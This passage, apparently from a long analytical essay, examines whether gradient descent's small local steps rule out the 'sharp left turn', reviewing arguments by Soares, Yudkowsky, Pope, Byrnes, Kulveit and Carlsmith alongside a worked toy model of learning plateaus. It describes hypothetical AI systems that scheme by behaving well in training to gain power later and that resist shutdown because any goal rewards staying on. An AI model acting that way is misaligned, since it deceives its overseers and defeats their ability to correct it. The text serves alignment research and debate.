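# Sudden capability jumps in AI training: does a view of gradient descent as local steering rule out the sharp left turn?

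## The sharp left turn and two pictures of training

The sharp left turn is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system quickly becomes able to work well in fields far from anything in its training, while its alignment fails to carry over. Alignment is the fit between what the system aims at and what its developers intend. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, named the event in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*. Researchers have argued about it since, partly over how AI systems acquire their abilities.

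Present-day AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure called gradient descent starts with random weights and changes them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. One reply to Soares is that if training only adjusts a single model in small local steps, and never picks a finished model from a large pool, then it seems that training should not produce a sudden leap to a far more general system. Whether that follows depends on exactly what Soares claimed and on how much the small size of the steps can rule out.

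### What Soares claimed

Soares guesses that some team will eventually train a system that generalizes well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, to the point where it could threaten the world more or less alone. It would probably get there without being trained specifically for its most skilled feats. On his account, the alignment that developers had observed in it would at the same time turn out to be shallow.

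Soares's explanation relies on attractors, states that a process tends toward from many different starting points. He thinks good general reasoning is an attractor because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every fact about sharing out apples. He concludes that a system trained far enough will slide into what he calls the capabilities well. But the system's goal is a free parameter of the well, since reasoning of the same quality can serve any number of goals. Soares sees no comparably strong attractor pulling a system's goals toward those of its developers.

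Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, made a parallel argument about feedback, which Steven Byrnes quotes in his January 2025 review of the debate, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which raise its training error, and gradient descent corrects the fault. But a system with the wrong goal may do well on every test case its developers try, and then training provides no signal that the goal is wrong. Yudkowsky expects this asymmetry from both natural selection and gradient descent, so his version of the argument does not depend on training being a contest among candidates.

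Soares illustrates the danger with a fictional company, OpenMind. Its staff use games and simulations to train an AI to pursue objectives described in English, let certain characters remove it from a game, refrain from strip-mining in *Minecraft* and answer moral dilemmas correctly. They also train it to stop convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. This works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities begin to generalize. The training against wishful thinking still works in new situations, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere, but the training to accept shutdown fails, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running.

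Soares relies throughout on an analogy with human evolution. He says in a footnote that he does not mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself into a better AI designer. That could produce the turn, but humans outstripped the other animals without being able to rewrite their own minds. He concedes that the model is awkward to test, because he considers success at aligning systems before the turn weak evidence about what happens after it. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a turn, though he cannot say in advance which ones.

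Alignment researchers who later tried to make the threat model more concrete split it into three main claims, with two optional additions to the claim about capabilities:

- Claim 1: capabilities generalize far. A system performs well in many domains that its training did not target, with no tuning for each domain.
- Claim 1a (optional): capabilities in all these domains generalize at the same time.
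- Claim 1b (optional): the generalization happens in a discrete phase transition, a term from physics for a qualitative change over a short stretch, and not continuously.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during the transition.
- Claim 3: humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system through it.

Abruptness appears only in claim 1b. It raises the risk, but the threat model does not depend on it. People might be helpless because the change is too fast to notice, but they might also notice it and still fail to make progress on alignment in time. A slow, visible spread of capabilities would satisfy all three main claims if the known alignment techniques stopped working one after another as it happened. Soares's language suggests a fast change (a "sharp" turn, capabilities that "leap"), but his argument from the attractor and the free parameter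 has no premise about speed.

The same breakdown lists ways a rapid transition could happen, some of which involve no training step. A system might improve steadily at many skills while lacking one that holds the others back, then become more effective at all of them once it gains that skill. The right input might draw out abilities already present in the trained weights, as a few worked examples in a prompt do with language models. Or the system might have a memory that grows with use until its contents reach a critical point. An argument about gradient descent doesn't apply to the last two cases, because the weights stay fixed in both.

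### One step of gradient descent

Write θ for the list of all a model's weights and L(θ) for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model with those weights does on its training data. Gradient descent repeats a single update:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

The gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight alone were increased slightly. The minus sign makes each weight move in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, η, is a small number that scales the step. Computing the loss on all the data at every step would take too much computation, so the usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the scale of this calculation.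 For each new batch of text, SGD calculates how much better or worse the whole model's predictions would have been if any one of its billions or trillions of weights had been slightly different.

Gradient descent is local in that each update depends only on the slope of the loss at the model's current weights. The update contains no information about better models elsewhere in the space of possible weights, and it provides no way to move directly to one.

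### Selection and control

People disagree about whether such a procedure chooses or steers. Abram Demski drew this distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), where he argued that the word "optimization" conflates two kinds of process. His example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. It constructs a candidate, such as a particular combination of weights for a neural network, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. After many rounds it outputs a single choice. A typical selection process can construct any candidate in the space, a candidate's quality does not depend on earlier attempts, and only the final output matters.

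His example of control is a heat-seeking missile. The missile has sensors and actuators, but it flies only one path, so it cannot try a hundred trajectories and keep the one that hit. Each correction affects both the result and which corrections remain possible. A thermostat is a simpler controller, which turns on the heat when a room is too cold without comparing possible futures for the room. One kind can also contain the other. A chess program is a controller with respect to the game, since it makes each move once and cannot take it back, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones.

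The local-steering view uses Demski's vocabulary but groups training with the missile, because only one model exists at any moment, feedback shifts its weights, and there is no stock of rival models to replace it. Demski places SGD "solidly" on the selection side, despite its imperfect feedback and even if it is restricted to small modifications. He describes local search as a selection process with a controller inside it. The controller chooses which candidate to look at next, while all the candidates remain available in principle. His comparison of offline and online algorithms helps to explain this classification. It is fine for gradient descent to run for millions of iterations before it does anything interesting, as long as the end product is good, but a missile doesn't have that leeway.

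The vocabulary is somewhat loose. A commenter on Demski's essay pointed out that natural selection, which should be the standard example of selection, fits his checklist poorly. It makes only local changes to existing organisms, and an organism's success depends heavily on what evolved before it. Demski agrees that natural selection looks more like an online algorithm than an offline one, and toward the end he considers that his distinction may distinguish between kinds of analysis more than kinds of object.

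The same disagreement came up in the comments on *Optimisation*, an essay on selective and predictive processes that lists gradient descent among the selective ones. One reader objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection and no real competition. Another answered that it can count as selecting among all the possible local steps, with the slope of the loss as the criterion. A mathematical result supports that answer. It assumes an idealized natural selection with a fixed fitness function, a genome made of continuous quantities, tiny mutations that are equally likely in every direction, and a single parent with two offspring, one of which survives to reproduce. The lineage then takes noisy steps that on average follow the gradient of fitness upward, much as SGD takes noisy steps down the gradient of the loss.

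Real evolution doesn't fully meet any of these assumptions, so the result does not make the two processes the same. But it weakens the case that locality alone distinguishes AI training from human evolution. A more robust difference is that natural selection acts on many organisms alive at the same time, whereas ordinary gradient descent has one set of weights, and its alternatives are the directions in which those weights could change.

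### Who argues from locality, and to what end

Several writers have drawn conclusions from the way SGD moves through the space of models, mostly about what goals trained systems will have. One example is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), in which Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute an argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training so as to gain power later. The argument is that schemers can have almost any goal, so there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. The number of functions that agree with all 992 examples has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of them give wrong answers elsewhere. Yet networks trained on the task generalize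 to sums outside the training examples.

Bad networks are also easy to find. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks with near-perfect accuracy on the training data but under 53 per cent on fresh data, where guessing would score 50. The weights of these networks were close to the path of an ordinary SGD run that ended at 98.5 per cent. Belrose and Pope conclude from this that SGD is nothing like drawing at random from the models that fit the data, and they put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The experiments are good evidence against random drawing, but they don't show whether networks improve gradually or suddenly. The argument would apply equally well to a network that improved steadily and to one that memorized its examples for most of a run, then quickly switched to the general rule.

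Alex Turner takes a similar view of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose an AI gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each update strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognizing trash and grasping it. The update does not strengthen thoughts about the reward itself unless the system was already having them and acting on them. Turner describes reward as chiseling cognition into the network through local updates, and he infers that systems trained this way will probably not come to value reward above other things. This is again a conclusion about values. Turner also accepts reasoning about selection as a way to generate possible failures, provided one then checks the mechanism behind them.

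Critics questioned the inference that because gradient descent is local, some ways of thinking are unreachable. One asked why the language model GPT-3 ever came to think about the meanings of words, rather than staying with statistical associations between them, if gradient descent cannot build a way of thinking that is not already there. The response was that SGD does produce image classifiers from random noise, but that each refinement depends on the weights already in place. In a related discussion, a commenter pointed out that a model with a very high reward can still be unreachable if all the models near it have a low reward and no path leads to it. Another thought this was less of an obstacle in supervised learning, because the training data supply the right answers and a space with so many dimensions always has some direction of escape. In reinforcement learning, the system's own behaviour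 shapes the data it learns from next, so early accidents can have lasting effects.

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* devotes a section to the path that SGD takes. One example, from the researcher Evan Hubinger, is a model that cares about collecting gold coins within the current training episode. If it cared about gold coins over all time, it would have a motive to score as well as possible in training so that it had opportunities to collect them later, and so it might earn more reward. But SGD cannot simply "hop" to the new goal. Each tiny change to the weights would have to increase reward, and it is unclear whether the goal's time limit could be relaxed gradually in a way that steadily increases the benefits of scheming. Carlsmith calls this a relatively strong objection to stories in which training turns a model into a schemer because scheming earns more reward. He does not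 rely on it fully, because SGD may "find a way" in a space with enough dimensions, and the path may not matter if training favours one kind of model strongly enough.

Pope comes closest of these writers to denying the sharp left turn itself. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), he finds no reason to expect a sudden burst of generality, but he bases his argument on how evolution differs from AI development, and he allows that fast progress could come by other routes.

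### The reply to Soares and its three readings

None of these arguments ends in the conclusion that gradient descent cannot jump. Put together from their materials, the reply to Soares would run as follows:

1. A sharp left turn requires training to replace a model of limited generality with a very different and far more general one, and to do so abruptly.
2. Abrupt replacement is what a selection process does, since it can pick any candidate it has scored, however unlike the previous one.
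3. Gradient descent keeps a single model and changes its weights by small steps, each of which depends on the slope at the present weights.
4. Small steps in the weights make for small changes in what the model can do.
5. Therefore, training by gradient descent should not produce a sharp left turn.

It is fair to say that gradient descent keeps one model and moves it by small steps, whatever we call that process. But requiring the turn to be abrupt makes the optional claim 1b part of the definition, so even a sound argument would not refute the rest of the threat model. Soares's defenders also need not accept that the turn requires selection. Mikhail Samin, in *Sharp Left Turn*, a review of Soares's essay, describes the turn as movement along the gradient, in which a loose collection of heuristics gives way to a coherent agent whose goals may be different. Soares's own image of sliding into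 a well also describes descent. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that small steps produce small changes, and that premise can mean at least three things.

It might mean that no large change happens in one step. This is close to true of the weights by construction. It holds for the loss wherever the slope changes slowly and the learning rate η is small, because one update then lowers the loss by about η times the squared length of the gradient. Behaviour, however, can change abruptly. A model that always gives the more probable of two answers will switch from wrong to right when the probability it assigns to the right answer rises from 49.9 to 50.1 per cent. Real steps are also not infinitely small, and Demski remarks that SGD can sometimes make performance dramatically worse for a while before it improves again. Even without these exceptions, the claim would rule out very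 little that anyone fears, since Soares nowhere says that the turn takes a single update.

A more demanding reading is that no large change happens within a small share of a run. The reply needs this reading to answer claim 1b. In a run of a million updates, one per cent is 10,000 updates, and that many small steps in a consistent direction can move the weights a long way. Limiting the length of each step does not make progress even across the run. Because the step is proportional to the gradient, a model can change slowly for a long time where the loss is nearly flat, then quickly once the slope steepens. When one internal mechanism displaces another within a small share of a run, the change can fairly be called a selection-like jump. Nobody picked the new mechanism from a pool of finished models, but someone who compared the model before and after might think so. Developers are often in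 this position because they test a model at intervals, and 10,000 updates may fall between two tests.

Finally, the premise might mean that training never reaches a model very different from the one it started with. This is false in general, since every run starts from random weights that can do nothing useful, and some runs end in a system that can hold a conversation or write a program. The narrower claim that remains is that SGD will struggle to reach a model if every route to it passes through worse ones. Carlsmith's gold coins may be such a case. But this is a reason to doubt that training will reach a particular model only if there is reason to believe such a barrier exists, and for general capability the presumption is that it doesn't. If each small improvement in reasoning lowers the loss a little, the loss keeps falling all the way to a very capable system, which is roughly what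 Soares means by an attractor. A barrier that kept training from reaching certain goals would be different and more welcome, but whether goals survive a jump in capability is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

### Four questions for any sudden change

The definition of gradient descent settles only the question about single steps, and only partly. Settling the rest requires looking at cases where something did change abruptly, and the word "jump" is used for very different kinds of events.

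A sudden jump may occur in the weights, in a circuit (a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation), in the model's behaviour, or only in its score on a test. One of these can jump while another changes gradually or not at all. For example, if a test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, the score can leap while the model's arithmetic improves gradually. One mechanism can also replace another without changing the score, if both produce the same answers on every test question.

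Training might move one model or select among alternatives, and those alternatives can exist in different places. They might be organisms in a population, separately trained models from which a company releases the best, or actions that a single system tries during reinforcement learning. They might also exist within one network. A commenter on *Optimisation* suggests that gradient descent applies selection pressure to circuits already present in the random starting weights. If something like this happens, steering and selection describe the same training run at different levels, and the local-steering view is correct about the whole network but uninformative about its parts.

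A sudden jump in ability would be much stronger evidence for the sharp left turn if it spanned many domains. Soares worries about a system that becomes capable across physics, bioengineering and psychology, and claim 1a is that everything generalizes together. A network that suddenly masters one kind of arithmetic problem shows that small steps can add up to an abrupt change, but not that a broad range of abilities can arrive in the same way.

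Sometimes a progress measure, a quantity that changes steadily while the visible ability is still flat, shows that a jump is developing. Whether humans could intervene depends as much on when the measure is discovered as on whether it exists. Once a run has finished and researchers know which ability appeared and which circuit produced it, they can often go back over the saved checkpoints and construct a quantity that rose smoothly. Developers in the middle of a run have a warning only if they already know what to measure.

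## Human evolution, the case behind the worry

Soares and Yudkowsky argue from human evolution because it is the only process known to have produced minds capable of science, or in Soares's words, "the one real example of intelligence being developed". For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection favoured animals whose genes spread through their own offspring or those of their relatives, a standard biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. It never selected for skill at rocket engineering, yet humans reached the Moon. With machines, humans also travel faster and higher and carry more than any other animal, so on Soares's account a single species sharply sped up the growth of abilities that had improved slowly for ages.

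He also uses human evolution to make an argument about goals. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and they cannot reason about genes. When humans came to understand how eating and mating serve their genes, they did not start doing either for that reason, and they invented condoms. Someone who had studied apes for a million years might have judged them well aligned with reproduction, and would have learned little about how their descendants would use contraception.

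Soares mentions but does not answer a reply he has often heard, that the decisive change was the invention of culture, which an AI cannot repeat because culture already exists. Quintin Pope develops a version of this reply into a full argument.

### Pope's explanation of the leap

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope separates two kinds of learning. Natural selection changes a species' genes slightly from one generation to the next. Within each generation, every brain also learns from experience, and it learns much faster. In most species, nearly everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies. In machine learning terms, natural selection is an outer optimizer, which adjusts the design of a learner, and the brain's own learning is an inner optimizer, which starts over after each outer step.

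Pope puts rough numbers on the waste. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every generational step of natural selection. Suppose that culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns:

1,200,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 120,000

Culture would then advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. This calculation is crude because it treats a brain update and a generational step as equal amounts of learning. Pope thinks a brain update probably involves more learning, which would widen the gap. Even if the estimate is much too high, culture still outpaces genes on these figures as long as more than about one part in 1.2 billion of what people learn in a lifetime persists.

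So on Pope's account, brains did not have to become more general suddenly. Ancestral brains improved smoothly as they grew larger or more efficient, but this mattered little as long as each generation's knowledge was lost when it died. Then people began to teach their children enough for knowledge to accumulate, so the enormous amount of learning that had always been lost was put to use. Human ability also became broad because people created material to learn from in one field after another, a process Pope identifies with science, while their brains hardly changed.

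### Why he finds no such reserve in AI training

AI developers put most of their computing power into training a single large model, and gradient descent changes that model's weights directly. They do not run billions of steps of learning, delete the result and then make one small change to the training recipe. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computation to tune the design of GPT-4, its leading language model in 2023, as it used in the final training run. Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop, but later work removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

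Developers also usually start each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that recovering the old computation would add little, because each leading model uses several times more than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, for example, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest one, which is far from a hidden factor of a billion.

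Pope argues that a developer could repeat the human leap by the same mechanism only by building an inner optimizer whose objective leaves out human values, giving it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer, and letting it run unsupervised. He compares this to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. If one carmaker's cars exploded for that reason, other carmakers would learn nothing from it.

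Byrnes objected in the comments that the conditions do hold one level up. He described the AI field as an outer optimizer, because people copy the methods that do well, and each training run as an inner optimizer with vastly more optimization power. Pope replied that no developer will suddenly have 100,000 to a billion times more computation than any before. But a training run might be much better than its predecessors for other reasons, such as an improved algorithm, and Pope agreed that such jumps are more likely. He argues only that human history gives no reason to expect them.

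He also leaves open two routes to a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in AI capabilities. AI systems might contribute to AI research, and progress would then accelerate sharply around the time they contributed more than humans. Or they might seek out their own training data, for instance by running and analysing biological experiments far faster than human scientists can. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, because neither would introduce a learning process many thousands of times faster than the one before it. Developers could also use existing systems to experiment with both routes in advance.

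### Is a leap with a known cause still evidence?

Pope concluded that forecasts of AI progress should not refer to evolution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, found this far too strong. He argues that requiring the causes to match would rule out most historical comparisons, since causes never match exactly. He also asks what people would have concluded if civilization had developed steadily over millions of years and humans had consciously pursued genetic fitness throughout. They would surely have found that reassuring about AI, he argues, so the opposite observation must be at least some evidence for concern.

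Pope answered in terms of probabilities. Let G be the hypothesis that some general factor makes optimization processes produce sharp left turns, and let J be the human leap. The strength of J as evidence for G is the ratio

P(J given G) / P(J given not-G)

Pope reads Soares as putting the probability of the leap near 1 if there is a general factor and near 0 if there isn't, which would make the leap very strong evidence for one. Pope puts both probabilities near 1, because learning was lost between generations until culture arrived, and that change would have produced the leap with or without a general factor. The ratio is then 1, so the leap is no evidence for a general factor. Mowshowitz imagines a world in which civilization develops slowly and steadily, which Pope considers close to impossible.

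The reasoning is valid, but the bottom number is near 1 only for someone nearly certain of Pope's explanation. A reader who gives that explanation even odds, and who thinks that if it is wrong the leap was very unlikely without G, should put the number at about 0.5. The ratio is then about 2, which is mild evidence for a general tendency, much weaker than Soares needs but stronger than Pope allows.

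Mowshowitz also thinks that Pope's two routes closely resemble culture. He compares an AI that improves AI training to people working out how to teach others, and an AI that gathers its own data to people preparing lessons for their children. He sees no reason to expect a modest speedup if many copies of an AI could do human researchers' work at machine speed. Pope replies that a fast takeoff is not by itself a sharp left turn, which also requires a sudden gain in generality and a failure of alignment. The definition supports this distinction, but a fast takeoff could still be hard for people to keep up with.

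### How well anyone understands the cause

Jan Kulveit disputes the explanation itself in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. Animals pass information to their young in many ways besides genes, including teaching, imitation, changes to conditions in the womb, and structures they leave behind, such as beaver dams. About a tenth of the neurons in certain areas of the monkey cortex are active both when a monkey performs a hand action and when it watches another do the same. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys have ample capacity to learn by copying. If passing on more learning brought such a large benefit for so little effort, it is odd that other species didn't do it.

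Pope's own arithmetic strengthens the objection. If culture changes faster than genes once one part in 1.2 billion persists, a chimpanzee that learns to crack nuts by watching its mother may already be past the threshold. Pope replied that the older channels are saturated. In his view, they give each generation a fixed head start, as when every young chimpanzee learns the same few skills, and only human culture carries an ever-increasing amount. Kulveit answered that copying could carry more than animals use it for, so something other than capacity must have held them back. The figure of 100,000 therefore explains less than it first seemed to, because it shows how fast culture can go once knowledge accumulates but not why accumulation began in one species.

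Kulveit suggests that culture may have been a second evolutionary process, in which ideas copy themselves from brain to brain and the more successful versions spread. This process would have taken off once each idea produced, on average, more than one copy of itself. He imagines a world in which a particular string of 128 bits, repeated exactly, works as a magic spell. A species might be well able to pass on the string but never find it. If it did find it, its fortunes would change abruptly. If the real cause was of this kind, any evidence the human case gives about AI favors discontinuity.

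The chronology suggests that the rise in human capabilities was not so sudden. A commenter on Kulveit's essay dates the first stone tools to about 2.5 million years ago, *Homo sapiens* to 300,000 years ago and farming to 12,000 years ago, so our species lived without farming for some 96 per cent of its existence. Farming then arose independently in six places, which a slow accumulation of knowledge or a change in climate could explain better than a lucky discovery.

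Another explanation bears more directly on AI. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on how quickly AI will advance, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or accumulate culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at both could therefore go untried for a long time. AI developers do aim at useful general abilities, so they are less likely to miss easy improvements. On this view, a leap is most likely in an ability that nobody has been training for.

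### Judging ideas and building on them

Byrnes also thinks Pope's account of accumulation is incomplete. Scientific progress needs people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope focuses on how much information passes between generations, and since language models already absorb human writing in bulk, he sees no leap left to make. But a system that takes in everything people have written will not get far beyond what people already know if it cannot tell which new ideas are right.

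Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They receive no new data, yet they come out knowing more mathematics. He calls this autonomous learning. AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, did something similar, but the rules of the game determined who had won. Proof assistants, programs that verify formal proofs step by step, provide a similar check in mathematics. Humans developed most of mathematics without such checks, relying on a sense of which ideas were plausible and fitted together. Byrnes calls this sense discernment, and he stresses that it improves with practice and works in any field, including those where no experiment can quickly settle a question.

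In Pope's simpler picture, an AI that teaches itself needs to be better at recognizing good work than at producing it, so that it can generate many attempts, score them and train on the best. He expects this to go furthest in chess and formal mathematics, because in most other fields the scores eventually stop reflecting real quality. Byrnes thinks the process could go much further before that happens if the scoring also improves. This difference largely explains why they disagree about how general a future leap would be.

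Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and proposes a replacement. He imagines a demigod, Ev, who designed the human brain 100,000 years ago, including its learning algorithm and innate drives, to make humans reproduce. She tested the design in Africa, left it running and returned in 2025 to find video games, hormonal birth control and abundant ice cream. Human genes have hardly changed since she left, so natural selection cannot explain her surprise. He adds that she would be even more surprised after another 100,000 years, since humans keep creating new situations for themselves. The human leap was therefore more than a one-time release of untapped ability. Byrnes nonetheless expects the AI equivalent to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

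### The argument restated in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to evolution in their 2025 book. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of its online supplement, uses squirrels to explain how the wrong goals arise. Squirrels had to survive winters long before they could understand them, so selection favoured an urge to hide nuts rather than a plan for having descendants. Humans similarly evolved a taste for sweetness when sweet foods were nourishing, but people can now manufacture sweets that provide little nourishment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent, too, to strengthen whatever drives are easiest to produce and useful at the time.

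They concede that the processes differ. The supplement notes that natural selection had to fit everything into a genome of about 750 megabytes and could learn only a few bits per generation, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight and learns far more from a thousand batches of text than selection does in a thousand generations. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, consider this difference enough to defeat the analogy, because selection tunes a learning algorithm indirectly, while gradient descent shapes the network that produces the behaviour, much as learning shapes a brain. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely come to condemn it too.

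Other critics prefer a comparison with selective breeding. Breeders choose the environment and the traits they want, as AI developers choose training data and rewards, and over thousands of years they turned wolves into animals that rarely attack people. This comparison is better than wild evolution in one way that matters for safety, because breeders watch each generation and can change course. But breeders, like natural selection, act on genes, and they see only the behaviour an animal shows in the kennel. If a breed of dog began to pass on and improve its own knowledge, the small differences between litters would not slow that improvement.

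All of these comparisons, from the squirrel to the dog, are mainly about which goals a system ends up with, and settling that dispute requires evidence from trained models. The 2025 restatement adds little to the case for suddenness.

### A leap outside the outer steps

The important fact about the human case for the local-steering view is that the fast learning took place outside the genome. Natural selection kept making small genetic changes throughout, and human brains 100,000 years ago were already much like ours. People's shared knowledge jumped, and their abilities jumped with it. The small size of selection's steps did not prevent this, because the jump did not happen through genetic change.

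Human evolution is an awkward case for both sides. The reply to Soares assumed that selection among candidates produces abrupt change and steering produces gradual change, but in human history natural selection was slow. The faster change came from brains that adjusted themselves step by step, which resembles steering, and communities that kept some ideas and dropped others, which resembles selection. However, the case includes no example of gradient descent, or anything like it, suddenly producing a more capable mind. It supports Soares's concern only if AI systems have some comparable way to learn outside training.

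It does support him on breadth. The same habits of inquiry worked on crops, metals, diseases and rockets, so human ability spread across nearly every field, as claim 1a requires, although this took thousands of years. An observer could in principle have predicted this spread by measuring how much knowledge each generation kept and added to. But archaeologists chose that measure in hindsight, and before farming it would have been one slowly changing feature of one species among many.

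### Learning outside training in AI

The simplest equivalent in AI is memory. In 2023 Kulveit pointed out that GPT-4 could not recall in a new chat what it had been told in an earlier one, and the book's supplement likens the models of 2024 to people with amnesia who remember their past but form no new memories. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now work around this by writing notes and reading them later. They can do this without any change to their weights, so the size of gradient steps doesn't limit what they can learn this way.

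Agents can build on one another's work too. Formal mathematics can combine all three of Byrnes's ingredients, since agents can propose steps, a proof assistant rejects the bad ones, and other agents can use every accepted result. In January 2025 Byrnes thought that public models did not have all three to any significant degree, because what they worked out was lost when a conversation ended unless developers trained it into the weights. A person who spots a mistake can drop the belief for good, and agents can partly do the same by keeping notes that they revise and share.

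Formal proofs can be checked perfectly, however, and the harder test is whether AI systems can accumulate sound ideas without such a check. Byrnes does not deny that language models have some discernment, and a chatbot can often give a decent answer when asked whether an idea is plausible. But this falls short of what a community of AI systems would need to correct and extend its own knowledge for years.

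Long chains of reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, may also look like an inner learning process. But developers can reward or penalize this reasoning during training, so gradient descent can act on it directly, whereas natural selection cannot act directly on what an animal thinks during its lifetime. If developers also trained the weights on what a model learns during use, they could steer that learning too, provided that someone checked what the model was learning.

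AI research by AI, the first of Pope's two routes, would also get around the limit on step size. Developers already use AI systems to write code and run experiments under human supervision. Gradient descent still trains every new model in small steps, but a better training method or better data changes the whole course of training, so the small steps do not limit how much one model can differ from the next.

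Developers can detect accumulating knowledge in an AI agent more easily than anyone could have in prehistoric humans. They can remove the agent's notes, measure how much its performance drops, and repeat the test after a month of work. If the drop stayed the same, that would suggest a head start like the one young chimpanzees get from their mothers. If it kept growing across many unrelated tasks, the process would be much closer to human culture.

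## A solvable model: how small steps add up to a jump

We can use simple algebra to test whether small steps in a model's weights rule out a jump in what the model can do. Human history can't settle this because it didn't involve gradient descent. Even a model with two weights, trained with arbitrarily small steps, can spend most of its training on a plateau, a long stretch in which a measured ability hardly changes, and then acquire the ability quickly.

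### Two weights

Suppose an ability needs two parts of a network to work together. One weight, a, determines how well the network detects some feature of its input, and another, b, how strongly that feature affects the answer. The strength of the ability is their product, w = ab, and training should bring it to 1. The error is

L = ½(1 − w)²

Let the learning rate shrink toward zero, and measure time t as the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. Each weight then moves continuously down its own slope:

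da/dt = b(1 − w)  and  db/dt = a(1 − w)

The slope for a contains b as a factor, so improving the detector hardly reduces the error while the rest of the network ignores it. The same is true the other way round. By the product rule, w changes at the rate (a² + b²)(1 − w), and if the two weights start out equal, a² and b² both equal w. So

dw/dt = 2w(1 − w)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing toward the limit of its food supply. At first w grows exponentially, but it is too small for the growth to be noticeable. If w starts at 0.000001, the ability reaches half its final strength at t = ½ ln(999,999), or about 6.9. The transition width, which is the time taken to go from 10 to 90 per cent of final strength, is ln 9, or about 2.2.

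### More parts and a longer wait

With n equal factors the same calculation gives

dw/dt = n w^(2 − 2/n) (1 − w)

For four factors this is 4w^(3/2)(1 − w). The growth rate now rises with w, so growth is slower at the start than exponential growth at a fixed rate, and faster later. The following times all assume that w starts at 0.000001.

| Equal factors | Time to halfway | Transition width | Width as a share of the time to 90% |
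|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 95% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 27% |
| 3 | 99 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 4 | 500 | 1.8 | 0.4% |

The rise takes about the same time in every row. Extra factors mainly lengthen the wait before it, which makes the rise look sharper on a graph of the whole run. The four-factor model's weights each start at about 0.03, which shortens its wait. If they started at 0.001, as the two-factor model's weights do, the wait would be about 500,000.

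Real training has a finite learning rate. At a rate of 0.001, the four-factor model needs about 500,000 updates to reach halfway, but only 1,800 to go from 10 to 90 per cent. No single update changes w by more than about 0.0007. Locality guarantees this limit, so the rise must take at least a thousand or so updates. But locality doesn't limit the length of the plateau, so the rise can still occupy a tiny share of the run. A developer who tested this model every 5,000 updates could easily see no ability in one test and nearly full ability in the next.

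The weights change less abruptly than the ability. At time 490, after 98 per cent of the wait, each of the four weights has reached 22 per cent of its final value, while w is only 0.0025 and the error has fallen by only half a per cent. Someone who could inspect the weights would therefore see the jump developing and could predict when it will happen. Throughout the plateau, 1/√w falls in an almost straight line, from 1,000 at the start to 800 at time 100, and extending that line to zero gives a jump near time 500.

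This forecast works only for someone who knows which weights matter and how many must work together. An observer who assumed ordinary exponential growth would measure an initial rate of 0.4 per cent per unit of time and expect the jump at about time 3,300. The progress measure exists from the first update, but the wrong formula gives a predicted time more than six times the actual one.

### From the formula to networks

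The two-factor equation is a special case of a result by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They studied deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, with no other operation between them. Such a network can compute nothing that a single layer could not, but its weights still multiply one another, so it learns in a very different way. The task splits into independent patterns linking inputs to outputs. If a pattern has strength s in the data, the network's version of it, u, grows according to

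τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. Strong patterns arrive first, since the time needed is roughly proportional to 1/s. A network can therefore learn in a series of separate steps, each after its own plateau, although nothing in the data or the training rule changes between them.

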